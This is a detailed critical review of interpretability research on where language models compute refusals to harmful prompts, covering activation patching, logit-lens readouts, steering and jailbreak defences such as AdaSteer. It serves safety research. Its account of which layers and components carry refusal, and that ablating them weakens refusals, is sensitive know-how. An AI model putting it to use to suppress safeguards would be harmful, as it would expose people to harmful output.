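Suppose that only three words can come next. One opens a refusal, one opens an answer, and one is irrelevant. On the harmful prompt their probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and on the harmless prompt they are 0.1, 0.9 and 0. The starting distance is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. A patch could then have any of these results:

| Output after the patch (refuse, answer, irrelevant) | Distance from harmless output | IE |
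|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 (no change) | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0 (same as harmless) | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1, 0, 0 (certain refusal) | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| 0, 0, 1 (irrelevant word) | 2.0 | −0.4 |

A negative effect shows only that the patch moved the output further from the harmless one, so the patch could have strengthened the refusal or broken the model.

A positive effect is ambiguous too, because the formula doesn't identify the refusal word. Suppose the likely next word were "shelter" after the harmful prompt and "shelf" after the harmless one. With the same probabilities as before, the starting distance would still be 1.6 and an even split would still score 0.8, although neither run contained a refusal.

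A patch can even score well just by making the model less certain. Suppose the model gives four possible words probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 on the harmless prompt, and 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0 on the harmful one. The starting distance is again 1.6, and a patch that flattened the output to 0.25 for every word would score 1.3.

Scores that compare the whole output are not unusual. Zhang and Nanda describe a score of the same form based on KL divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, and consider it a reasonable choice for finding circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that such a score also tracks variation that researchers may not care about. In a study of refusal, that includes every difference in how a text about bombs and a text about books would continue.

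Other researchers have scored specific words instead. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023), which Ganguli and Moraffah cite, tracked the probabilities of two answers, one for the donor prompt and one for the recipient prompt. He et al., who supplied the prompt pairs, built a list of refusal words and a list of affirmative words and measured how components affected each.

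The size of an effect is also hard to judge because it can't exceed the starting distance between the outputs, which Ganguli and Moraffah do not report. An effect of 0.15 would be three quarters of the available change if the outputs began 0.2 apart, but only a tenth if they began 1.5 apart. When using logit differences, Zhang and Nanda avoid this problem by dividing each effect by the starting gap.

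### Late MLP blocks and quiet attention

Patching the MLP update in late layers moved the output towards the harmless one, by these amounts:

| Model | Type | Effect of late MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | base | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | base | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | chat | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | base | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | chat | 0.05 |

Most attention blocks had an effect near zero. The main exception was layer 0, the first layer, where the effect was strongly negative in every model. MLP blocks in the final layer also had negative effects, most clearly in the Llama models.

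The result for MLP blocks is much weaker in Llama than in Qwen. Most of the other MLP blocks in the Llama models had effects between 0 and −0.02, so the 0.01 effect in the base model is no larger in magnitude than the background.

Ganguli and Moraffah infer that late MLP blocks cause harmful output, but that inference depends on whether the models complied with the harmful prompts. If a model refused, and substituting an MLP update from the harmless prompt moved its output towards that of the harmless prompt, then the original update was supporting the refusal. Finding the source of harmful compliance requires making the substitution in runs where the model complied, and the analysis doesn't separate prompts that the models refused from prompts that they answered. In the abstract, Ganguli and Moraffah attribute harmful generation to failures in MLP blocks, while in the conclusion they say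 that late MLP blocks generate refusal signals. The same positive effects can't establish both claims.

Comparing base and chat models gives some indication of whether refusal was involved. If late MLP blocks mattered because they produced refusals, instruction tuning should have increased their effect. In Qwen2.5-7B the effect was 0.15 both before and after tuning, and the largest effect in the study came from a base model. In Llama-3.2-3B the effect did increase, from 0.01 to 0.05, but the change is small and the scale is uncertain.

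Late MLP blocks also matter in tasks unrelated to safety. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, questions such as "How much is 11 plus 17?" and patched in activations from a question with different numbers. At the last token, they found large effects for attention in layers 11 to 18 and for MLP blocks around layer 20. A peak in late MLP blocks could therefore reflect their general role in choosing the next word.

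Stolfo and colleagues then ran a control that the study of harmful prompts lacks. They chose pairs of questions with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The effect of the late MLP blocks dropped sharply, while the attention effects followed much the same pattern across layers. This suggests attention was carrying the numbers and the late MLP blocks were writing the answer.

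An equivalent control for refusal would pair two requests on different topics that are either both harmful and refused or both harmless and answered. If late MLP blocks had the same effect in those pairs, the effect would reflect the topic rather than the harm.

No single attention block, apart from those at the ends of the network, made much difference to the output under this score, but attention could still play an important role. Each patch replaced the update of only one attention block. If several blocks copy the same information to the last token, the others can still supply it when one is patched, as in the earlier example of a model with two detectors of danger. The early layers could also have brought the information together before the patched block ran.

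### A bomb, a book and a calorimeter

Ganguli and Moraffah examined one pair of prompts more closely in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the tutorial on making a bomb and the tutorial on making a book. They patched whole layers and recorded the most probable next token:

| Layer patched | Top token before the patch | Top token after the patch | IE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | "calor" | full stop and line break | 0.1125 |
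| 22 | "calor" | "shelter" | 0.2633 |
| 24 | "calor" | "shelter" | 0.1304 |
| 27 (final) | "calor" | "shell" | −0.0806 |

They interpret the change of token as "a bypassing of safety guardrails". But the tokens make more sense as continuations of "bomb", since none of them begins a refusal or an answer. "Calor" is probably the start of "calorimeter", since a bomb calorimeter is an instrument that measures the heat released by burning. "Shelter" gives "bomb shelter", and "shell" gives "bombshell".

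If so, the model was continuing the user's sentence. Chat models often do this when they receive text without a chat template, and Ganguli and Moraffah do not mention using one. The last token of the prompt would then be "bomb" instead of a marker that opens the reply, and the experiment would have measured which word follows "bomb".

Outputs from a later part of the study fit this explanation. When asked to develop a video game that glorifies violence against civilians, the model originally produced ", including children,", which extends the request. For the bomb tutorial, its original output began "explosive device made by". These examples don't prove that every prompt failed to produce a refusal. But for the one pair whose tokens the study reports, patching changed one continuation of "bomb" into another, and the largest effect in the table, 0.2633, came from a change that involved no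 safety decision.

### Whole-layer patches that should have worked everywhere

The whole-layer experiment replaced the residual streams of all tokens at a layer with those from the harmless run. In all six models the effect was close to zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the final layer. The larger models had positive effects over a wider range of layers, while the smaller ones had a brief spike.

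These curves conflict with the rule that replacing every residual stream at one layer reproduces the donor's output. After such a patch, P_patched equals P_harmless, so the second distance in the formula is zero. The indirect effect then equals the starting distance, which is the same at every layer and cannot be negative.

The bomb and book example also breaks the rule. After a full replacement, the top token for every patch would have been the one the model favours after the book prompt. Instead, the patches produced three different top tokens, two of which continue "bomb", a word that should no longer have had any influence. The patch must therefore have differed from its description.

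The experimenters may have handled token positions differently. They also describe the measurement as independent of individual token positions, so the curves may average the results of patching one position at a time. Most such patches would have little effect in the middle layers, which could explain the low values there. The value at the final layer would still have to be positive, because replacing the last token's vector there gives exactly the harmless output.

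Prompts of unequal length could produce a negative value. If the harmless prompt is one token longer and positions are matched from the beginning, the harmful prompt's last token receives the vector from the harmless prompt's second-to-last token. That vector predicts the harmless prompt's last token instead of the text after it, so the patched output may resemble neither original output. Zhang and Nanda avoid this by swapping in words with the same number of tokens. Ganguli and Moraffah give no rule for pairs of unequal length. But "an bomb" and "a book" probably have the same number of tokens, so length doesn't explain the negative value for that pair.

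Until the cause is known, the whole-layer curves can't be used to locate anything. They were meant to show three stages, in which the middle layers pass information along, the late layers shift the output from refusal to compliance, and the final layer determines the outcome.

### Why the last tokens matter most

For another set of patches, Ganguli and Moraffah divided each prompt into four equal groups of tokens. Patching the last quarter had by far the largest effect, mainly in the late layers. Patching single tokens in this group had nearly as much effect as patching the whole group, but copying one token's harmless vector to every position in its group had much less effect.

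The mediation study suggests that the end of a prompt matters because it often contains context that makes a request acceptable, such as "in a video game". A simpler explanation is that a patch in the late layers has few chances left to influence the next word unless it is applied at the last token. If so, the last quarter of the prompt would matter most for any behaviour, including arithmetic.

The prompts also make this result more likely, because the word that differs is often at or near the end, as with "bomb" and "book". The choice of score may exaggerate it further. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on factual recall, the combined effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when they measured probabilities, but 1.22 times when they measured logit differences.

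In the early layers, patching the first quarter of the prompt had no effect. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the two runs contain identical vectors until the first word that differs. Where the first quarter of both prompts reads "Write a tutorial", the patch replaces each vector with itself. Ganguli and Moraffah think the lack of effect might explain why adversarial text at the start of a prompt is so successful at producing harmful output, but patching identical vectors would have no effect anyway.

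### The proposed gate

Ganguli and Moraffah combine their results into a three-step sequence: early attention detects that the prompt is harmful, late MLP blocks compute a response along with a signal to refuse or comply, and a sparse set of neurons in the final layer acts on that signal. The evidence for the first and last steps consists mostly of negative effects.

The researchers argue that the negative effect of attention in layer 0 shows that it establishes the harmfulness of the prompt. But by their definition, a component that carries information responsible for the harmful output should have a positive effect, because patching in the harmless version removes that information. A negative effect in layer 0 more likely means that the patch disrupted how the model processed the prompt. The patch combines an attention update from one prompt with token embeddings from another, and every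 later block receives this mixture. Large effects at the start of a network also needn't be specific to the task. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP block in GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task is.

The captions for the heat maps of these results describe a negative effect "across all Attention blocks when utilized in layer" 0, and a negative effect of the final MLP block across all layers. This wording suggests that the maps have two layer axes, one for the layer an update came from and one for the layer it was inserted into, but the equations describe only patches within the same layer. If the experimenters did insert updates from other layers into layer 0, damage to the output would be unsurprising.

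For the final layer, they propose that the patch pushes the model to comply after earlier layers have signalled refusal, and that this conflict makes the output collapse. A much more ordinary mechanism would have the same effect. Suppose the last MLP block lowers the leading word's logit by 1 to limit overconfidence. On the harmful prompt, it lowers word A's logit from 3 to 2, while word B's stays at 0. On the harmless prompt, it lowers B's logit from 3 to 2, while A's stays at 0.

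Patching the harmless update into the harmful run lowers B instead of A. The logits become 3 for A and −1 for B, so the probability of A rises from 0.88 to 0.98. This moves the output further from the harmless one, giving an indirect effect of about −0.2. The block has no information about harm, and its effect would be negative in both base and chat models. Researchers have found components in real models that suppress the leading answer, including two attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the correct name in a sentence-completion task.

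Evidence that the gate is sparse comes from the smallest patches. Ganguli and Moraffah split the MLP vector into short runs of neighbouring values and patched each run separately. In their example, a vector of 2,048 values gives 1,024 pairs per layer. Average effects were on the order of 0.0001. They rose somewhat in the late layers and turned negative in the last layer, but most models showed no statistically significant peak.

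The study concludes from the absence of large effects at this level that a highly sparse set of neurons controls harmful output. An evenly spread influence explains the numbers at least as well. If each of 1,024 pairs had an effect of 0.0001 and the effects added up, the total would be about 0.1, roughly the size of the late MLP effect in Qwen2.5-7B. If a sparse set were in control, a few pairs should have large effects, though an average over all pairs would hide them. The formula also patches slices of the block's output, so the patched values appear to be coordinates of the MLP update, not neurons inside the block.

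The same patches changed the most probable token more often in the last layer than elsewhere. This is the most direct sign that the last layer is special, but it could occur without a gate, because no later block can offset a change made there.

### Two attempts to use the result

Ganguli and Moraffah also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a jailbreak defence from *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The defence adds two vectors to the residual stream during a run, one pushing towards refusal and the other towards compliance. The refusal vector is stronger for suspected jailbreaks, and the compliance vector is stronger for ordinary questions. In the *AdaSteer* tests, the defence raised the share of jailbreaks that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct resisted from 41% to 92%, averaged over seven kinds of attack.

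With AdaSteer in place, the average effect of patching a layer fell from 0.0119 to 0.0007. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that the defence makes a model robust by preventing its internal components from entering harmful states.

The way AdaSteer works suggests a different reason. It steers every layer and every token position. If an experimenter patches layer 10 of this 28-layer model, the defence goes on to add its vectors in the 17 layers that follow. Assuming the strengths remain those chosen for the harmful prompt, these additions push the output back towards where it was. A patch would then have little effect because the defence keeps repeating its intervention, even if the model's own blocks work exactly as before. (The rule about whole-layer replacement wouldn't apply here, since the later layers would depend on the prompt through those strengths.)

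A small average can also arise because positive effects in some layers cancel negative ones in others. Or the defended model may have given similar outputs for both prompts, in which case the starting distance would be small and no patch could have a large positive effect. The averages alone can't distinguish these cases from a robust refusal.

Finally, Ganguli and Moraffah built their own defence. At the three layers with the largest effects, they added a vector that moved the residual stream towards its "harmless" representation. This improved the defence by about 4%, as judged by a language model that evaluated the outputs.

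An improvement of that size is weak evidence about location without a comparison. The same vector might have worked as well in the middle layers, and a random vector of the same length might have changed some outputs too. Kompella and Mahajan found that repeated steering in Sarvam-30B restored far more refusals at layer 8 of 19 than at layer 14.

The direction of steering is also odd. Arditi and colleagues found that chat models refuse less when they lose the component that separates harmful from harmless prompts, so making a harmful prompt look harmless should weaken refusals. One of the three printed examples did become a refusal ("I can't answer that."), but the bomb tutorial turned into "shell costume for a costume party". Ganguli and Moraffah count this as a successful defence because the output is harmless, though it looks more like a change of subject than a refusal.

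### What the block comparison still supports

The comparison between MLP and attention blocks is the most useful part of the study because it doesn't depend on the whole-layer curves or the proposed gate. If the block patches worked as the equations describe, late MLP updates in the Qwen models account for part of the difference between the next-word predictions for two similar prompts, and for more of it than any single attention update at a similar depth. In Llama, the difference between MLP and attention updates is slight.

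Even in Qwen, that difference may originate before the late MLP blocks, since their updates depend on what earlier layers have added. Scores based on probabilities can also make a gradual change look abrupt. The late spike may therefore mark where the predicted word changes after a longer build-up.

Testing whether the late MLP blocks write refusals in particular requires an experiment in which the model is about to refuse. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* comes closer to this, because it runs instruction-tuned models with their chat templates, measures them at the answer boundary and scores refusal words against compliance words.

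## Reading harmfulness and writing refusal in 36 model checkpoints

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (October 2026), Weng, He and colleagues argue that attention makes the harmfulness of a request readable, mostly in early layers, and that late MLP blocks then turn it into a refusal. No other study offers as much evidence for this division. But most of the evidence that refusals form late comes from reading mid-network vectors as if they were finished outputs, and the intervention experiments targeted layers nearer the middle of the network.

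The study compared 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair is a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which makes 36 checkpoints (saved versions of a model). The prompts came from JailbreakBench, which matches each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar sentence structure. Weng and colleagues took measurements at the answer boundary in the instruction-tuned models and at the last prompt token in the base models.

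### What a block reads and what it writes

Weng and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention update and each MLP update to find where harmfulness is readable, using 70 pairs of prompts for training and 30 for testing. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

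An update can contain information that the residual stream already had. The separability gain measures what the update adds:

separability gain = AUC(stream after the update) − AUC(stream before the update)

If a probe on the stream scores 0.90 both before and after an MLP update, the gain is zero, even if a probe on the update alone scores 0.85.

Refusal needs its own measure, since the steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. Weng and colleagues took the residual stream at a given depth and applied the network's final normalisation and output matrix to it, as if no layers remained. This gives a logit for every word. Their refusal readout, R, compares eight words that tend to open refusals, such as "Sorry", "cannot" and "I", with eight that tend to open answers, such as "Sure", "Here" and "First":

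R = log(sum of exp(logit) over refusal words) − log(sum of exp(logit) over compliance words)

After the last layer, R is the natural logarithm of the odds of the refusal words against the compliance words. If R is 2, the refusal words together are about 7.4 times as probable as the compliance words.

The refusal that an update writes is the change it makes to R:

refusal written = R(stream after the update) − R(stream before the update)

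Some updates may raise R whatever the request, for example by promoting "I". Weng and colleagues therefore subtracted each block's average change in R on harmless prompts from its average change on harmful ones. This gap is 2 for a block that raises R by 3 on harmful prompts and by 1 on harmless ones, and 0 for a block that raises it by 3 on both.

Unlike the effects of patches, these amounts always sum exactly to the change in R from the bottom of the network to the top, because each block's update starts where the previous one ended. At the answer boundary, R starts at the same value for harmful and harmless prompts, because the token there is the same template marker. The gaps therefore sum to the difference between the model's final outputs on the two kinds of prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP gaps summed to 12.32 and the attention gaps to −0.05. The total of 12.27 corresponds to odds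 of a refusal word that are roughly 200,000 times as high after a harmful request as after a harmless one.

Like the direct contributions in the toy model, this accounting attributes everything a block writes to that block, even when an earlier block supplied the input.

### Early attention and late MLP blocks

Averaged over layers, attention updates had a higher probe AUC than MLP updates in all 36 checkpoints. The difference was largest in early layers and shrank with depth. Separability gains differed more sharply. Attention updates made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate, mainly in early layers, while gains from MLP updates were near zero or slightly negative. Probes could still detect harmfulness from MLP updates better than chance, so these updates mostly repeated information already in the residual stream.

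Part of this result follows from the architecture. The marker at the answer boundary is the same for every request, so an MLP block there can only use differences between requests that attention has already brought in. Some attention block therefore had to raise separability before any MLP block could, and the same would be true of a probe for cooking or football. The architecture doesn't determine how early the information arrives, or how little the MLP blocks then do to make it easier to read.

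Refusal showed the reverse pattern. In every instruction-tuned model, the MLP gaps summed to more than the attention gaps, and the largest positive MLP gaps lay near the end of the network. Attention blocks wrote against refusal as well as for it. In the instruction-tuned models, the ratio of negative to positive amounts was 1.20 for attention blocks and 0.32 for MLP blocks.

### What post-training changed

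Post-training, the step from base model to chat model, didn't systematically make harmfulness easier to read from attention or MLP updates. The gap in readability between the two widened somewhat, mainly because harmfulness became harder to read from the MLP updates.

Refusal writing did change, with the sum of the MLP gaps rising in all 18 pairs and the sum of the attention gaps rising in 12.

| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
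|---|---|---|
| Specificity of MLP writing | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Specificity of attention writing | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Negative-to-positive ratio, MLP | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Negative-to-positive ratio, attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Share of positive MLP writing in the final quarter of layers (median) | 23% | 64% |

Specificity tests whether blocks simply push harder on all words. To calculate it, Weng and colleagues replaced their two word lists with 16 pairs of control lists drawn from the vocabulary, then divided the positive writing for the real lists by the median for the controls. The MLP blocks of base models scored 1.10, so they favoured refusal words only slightly more than arbitrary ones.

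Some increase in writing was inevitable. The gaps of all the blocks sum to the difference in final output, so their total must grow when a model learns to open its replies to harmful requests with "I" or "Sorry" and its replies to harmless ones with "Here". Specificity should rise too, since random words rarely open either kind of reply. The informative result is that the growth occurred so consistently in MLP blocks.

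The last row of the table supports the claim that refusals form late. In base models, the final quarter of the layers accounted for close to 25% of the refusal writing, about what an even spread over the layers would give. After post-training, its share was 64%, and it was 66% in models with reasoning switched on.

But the two columns also differ in input, because the instruction-tuned models received their chat template and the base models did not. Weng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on six pairs, giving both models in each pair the same plain text, which ended in "Assistant response:". They measured both at the final colon.

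| Model | Sum of MLP gaps, base | Sum, instruction-tuned | Final-quarter share, base | Share, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

MLP blocks again wrote more refusal after post-training in every pair, but the share written in the final quarter of layers rose in only two pairs and fell in four. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B both gained a good deal of refusal writing, but less than a quarter of the positive amount was in those layers. Post-training therefore strengthens MLP refusal writing regardless of format, while its concentration in the last layers seems to depend on the chat template. Weng and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and describe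 the depth profile as sensitive to context.

The choice of words matters less. Tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B compared the original pair of word lists with three others, two of them derived from words that separated the model's refusals from its answers. MLP blocks wrote more than attention blocks in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and list pair. The exception was Qwen3-8B with a longer list that included "illegal" and "request", where attention wrote slightly more (7.73 to 7.16). The largest MLP gap was in the last layer in 11 of the 12 combinations.

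### Refusal during written reasoning

Six of the Qwen models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which often puts hundreds of tokens between the request and the start of the reply. Weng and colleagues took measurements at several points across this span. Probes could detect harmfulness at all of them, though less well in the middle of the reasoning than at its start and end. The summed MLP gaps were small a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the answer boundary. Attention showed no comparable jump.

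The reasoning itself doesn't cause the jump. With reasoning switched off, the median at the answer boundary was still 13.94 for MLP blocks, compared with −1.47 for attention.

The jump in R marks the point at which the model is about to put a refusal into words, which may come after it has decided to refuse. The readout compares words that open a reply, and a model in the middle of its reasoning is rarely about to produce one. If its next words are "the user is asking", R can be low even when the model has already decided to refuse. The jump therefore does not show that the models recognise harm throughout and decide to refuse only at the end.

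Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a different timeline in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They trained a probe to predict refusal from a reasoning model's internal vectors and applied it to every token up to the end of the reasoning. The probe's score rose gradually and levelled off well before the answer. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens in poorly aligned models, but little or not at all in Qwen3's reasoning models.

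Yin and colleagues' probe may have learned to detect harmful subjects rather than refusal, because its examples of refusal were replies to harmful prompts and its other examples came from an ordinary chat dataset. If so, its plateau during the reasoning would be further evidence that harmfulness stays readable, as Weng and colleagues found. Neither timeline shows when these models commit to refusing.

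### Why vocabulary readouts favour late layers

The same difficulty affects comparisons between layers. The logit lens maps a vector from inside the network directly to the vocabulary. It is accurate after the last layer, where the network itself uses that mapping, but it works at earlier layers only if they store information in the same form as the last one.

Suppose that a middle MLP block records a refusal along an axis that the output matrix ignores, and that the last MLP block copies the recorded value onto the axis for "Sorry". R stays flat until the last layer, so the refusal is attributed entirely to the last block, even though it wouldn't occur without the middle block's update. This error always favors later blocks. Since the amounts written must sum to a fixed total, any refusal information that the readout misses in early layers is attributed to whichever later block writes it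 along an axis the readout detects. The alternative word lists can't correct this, because they all use the same mapping.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues documented the problem in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which Weng and colleagues cite for their readout. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave some words too much probability until the very end of the network. The tuned lens, their remedy, adds a correction for each layer, trained to match the layer's readout to the model's final output as closely as possible. Weng and colleagues used the logit lens, which doesn't have this correction.

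The tuned lens can make a computation appear to start much earlier than the logit lens does. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model gets from "best of times" to "worst". The logit lens shows the relevant activity only in layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens shows it from layer 3, where an MLP unit already promotes "worst".

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) applied a tuned lens to two of the models that Weng and colleagues studied. They asked open-ended questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and tracked the probability of the word that usually opens a refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B that word is "I", which began 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other replies. Its probability rose gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25, out of 32 layers. In Qwen3-8B, the probability of the opening word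 rose from layer 16 to layer 35, out of 36. In both models, the lens began to pick up a refusal before the halfway point.

Refusal appears much later in an uncorrected readout of a similar model. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tracks the word "sorry" through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 17 refusals. The word was never top-ranked before layer 22, and by layer 23 it was top-ranked in all 17. The paper warns that the layer where a word becomes top-ranked need not be the layer where the model comes to refuse.

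Researchers at Anthropic introduced another correction, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the residual stream affects the model's output at that token and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The lens revealed meaningful content in layers where the logit lens gave noise. After post-training, words related to safety concerns appeared in the readout while the model was still reading the user's message. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the word the model was about to produce. Measuring with a list of words that open replies will therefore mainly detect what happens in those last layers.

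Some information that affects behaviour may never be represented as words. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, extracted vectors that make a model perform simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, and added them to the residual stream. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, but the answers could be decoded with the logit lens only at layers 28 to 32. In 14 cases, steering worked even though the answer could not be decoded with the logit lens at any layer, and a simple tuned lens recovered it in only one of them. None of these tasks involved refusal, and early steering has the usual advantage of leaving more layers to act on the vector. But the experiments show that a vector can control an output without being decodable as that output.

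Corrected lenses may instead show the refusal too early. Barez and colleagues point out that a tuned lens learns to predict the final output, so it can skip the steps in between. If a model nearly always refuses harmful requests, the lens can learn to translate "this is harmful" into "I", and will then show a refusal at a layer that only represents the harm. For Llama-3.1-8B, layer 11 may be too early an estimate of where the refusal forms, and the final layer is probably too late.

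Writing can also be measured along the refusal direction instead of through the vocabulary, and this can rank components differently. Reblitz-Richardson measured the refusal signal along such a direction in OLMo-3-7B and found that most of it came from attention.

### Patching single updates in both directions

The causal tests largely avoid this bias, because Weng and colleagues scored them by R after the last layer, where the readout is exact. They began with activation patching in 31 configurations, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. In each test, they replaced a single attention or MLP update at the answer boundary with the corresponding update from a matched prompt. They patched from harmful prompts into harmless ones and from harmless prompts into harmful ones.

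Attention and MLP patches from harmful prompts generally raised the final readout, and those from harmless prompts generally lowered it. The effects of attention were more visible in the middle and later layers, although the separability gains were concentrated in the early ones. By this test, attention's updates matter most to the refusal in later layers than those where attention first makes harmfulness readable.

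Weng and colleagues also measured how each patch changed the amount of refusal that the same layer's MLP block wrote. MLP patches changed this amount in the expected direction, and attention patches had a smaller and less consistent effect. The MLP result is weak evidence, because an MLP patch replaces the update being measured. The attention result is more useful. An attention update can alter the refusal without immediately changing much of what the next block writes, so its influence must reach the output some other way, perhaps through several later blocks.

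### Restoring the MLP updates downstream

A second set of experiments tested whether attention acts through those later MLP blocks. It used three runs for each pair of prompts:

- The clean run processes the recipient prompt without any change.
- The patched run replaces the attention updates in a chosen group of layers with updates from the donor run.
- The restored run makes the same replacement, but also resets the MLP updates in a later group of layers to their values from the clean run.

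As in the last row of the toy model's table, the restored MLP blocks can't respond to the attention patch, so R should return towards its clean value if attention affects the refusal through them. The share of the effect that restoration blocks is

share blocked = (R patched − R restored) / (R patched − R clean)

If R is −4 in the clean run, 2 in the patched run and −2 in the restored run, the patch raises R by 6, and restoration blocks 4 of that increase, or 67%.

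The layer groups come from Sentinel, a system that chooses whether to add a reminder about safety or helpfulness before the model replies. It uses two signals, harmfulness readings from attention and refusal writing from MLP blocks. Across eight models, its average error rate was 30.3% with both signals, 38.1% with only the attention signal and 35.0% with only the MLP signal.

With reasoning switched off, restoration blocked 64% of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B when the donor was harmful. Patching harmless attention updates into harmful prompts had no clear effect in Llama, so there was nothing to block. For the two patching directions, restoration blocked 65% and 69% of the effect in Qwen3-8B, 82% and 87% in Gemma-4-12B, and only 19% and 11% in Qwen3.5-9B.

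In three of the four models, most of the attention patch's effect on refusal passed through a few MLP blocks. Two controls help show how specific this is to MLP blocks and to those layers.

To control for block type, Weng and colleagues restored attention updates instead of MLP updates at the same later layers. They chose the layers using half of the prompt pairs and ran the test on the other half, pooling the results from both directions.

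| Model | Blocked by restoring MLP updates | Blocked by restoring attention updates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82.8% | 19.2% |

A negative value means that restoration increased the patch's effect. In Llama and Qwen, later attention blocks had apparently been counteracting the patch, and resetting them stopped this.

MLP blocks clearly account for more of the effect in this test, but its design favors them. The patch changes the residual stream only at the answer boundary. Later attention blocks at that position still take input from the vectors of all the earlier tokens, which come from the clean run. The patch can change the attention weights on those tokens, but not their vectors. An MLP block's only input is the altered vector, so MLP updates should respond more strongly to such a patch in any task. A similar test on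 another choice, such as the language of a reply, would show how much of the difference is specific to refusal.

To control for location, Weng and colleagues restored the same number of MLP updates in randomly chosen layers after the patched attention, using one random set of layers per model.

| Model | Donor prompt | Blocked by chosen layers | Blocked by random layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | harmful | 64% | 49% |
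| Qwen3-8B | harmful | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | harmless | 69% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-12B | harmful | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma-4-12B | harmless | 87% | 84% |

The chosen layers blocked more of the effect than the random ones in every row, but only slightly more in Gemma. Several different sets of MLP blocks can evidently interrupt the effect. In Llama, three of the five random layers were also among the five chosen ones, and in Gemma one of the four was. The two sets were entirely separate only in Qwen3-8B, where the chosen layers had the clearest advantage.

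### Changes in actual refusals

A shift in R needn't change what a model does, so Weng and colleagues also let each run produce a complete reply and had a language model judge whether it refused. These are the counts for 100 pairs with reasoning off:

| Model | Harmless requests refused: clean, patched, restored | Harmful requests answered: clean, patched, restored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11, 24, 14 | 8, 10, 10 |
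| Qwen3-8B | 11, 39, 14 | 7, 16, 11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29, 29, 31 | 2, 2, 3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14, 58, 16 | 4, 22, 5 |

The most striking result was in Gemma, which refused 58 of 100 harmless requests instead of 14 when its attention updates in four layers were replaced with those from harmful prompts. Restoring four MLP updates brought the number back down to 16. This is much better evidence than a readout alone, because the patch changed whole replies and the restoration changed them back.

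Patching in the other direction had a smaller effect. When Gemma received attention updates from harmless prompts, it answered 22 harmful requests instead of 4 and still refused most of the rest. So the patched attention layers were sufficient for a refusal more often than they were necessary. The six heads that Arditi and Obeso found in Llama 2 showed a similar asymmetry.

In Qwen3.5-9B, the attention patch changed almost nothing, perhaps because the chosen layers were wrong for this model. The patches also had little effect when models reasoned before answering. In that case, Gemma refused 9 harmless requests instead of 8. By the time a model answers, its written reasoning probably contains a judgment of whether the request is acceptable, and other attention layers can still use it.

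### The restored layers and the final quarter

The readouts place most refusal writing in the final quarter of the network, and the restoration tests identify MLP blocks that carry the effect of attention. These are different blocks. With layers numbered from 0, the experiments used the following ones:

| Model | Attention patched: main test, held-out test | MLP restored: main test, held-out test | Final quarter |
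|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11–13, 10–17 | 14–18, 22–23 | 24–31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18–21, 16–19 | 21–23, 20–23 | 27–35 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25–28, 24–28 | 32–35, 32–35 | 36–47 |

In Llama, the main test restored MLP blocks around the middle of the network, at relative depths of 0.45 to 0.58. In all three models, the restored layers lie below the final quarter. The patched attention layers begin about a third of the way up in Llama and about halfway up in the other two models. The causal evidence therefore links attention near the middle with MLP blocks between the middle and the three-quarter mark, and the phrase "early attention, late MLP" describes only the probes and readouts.

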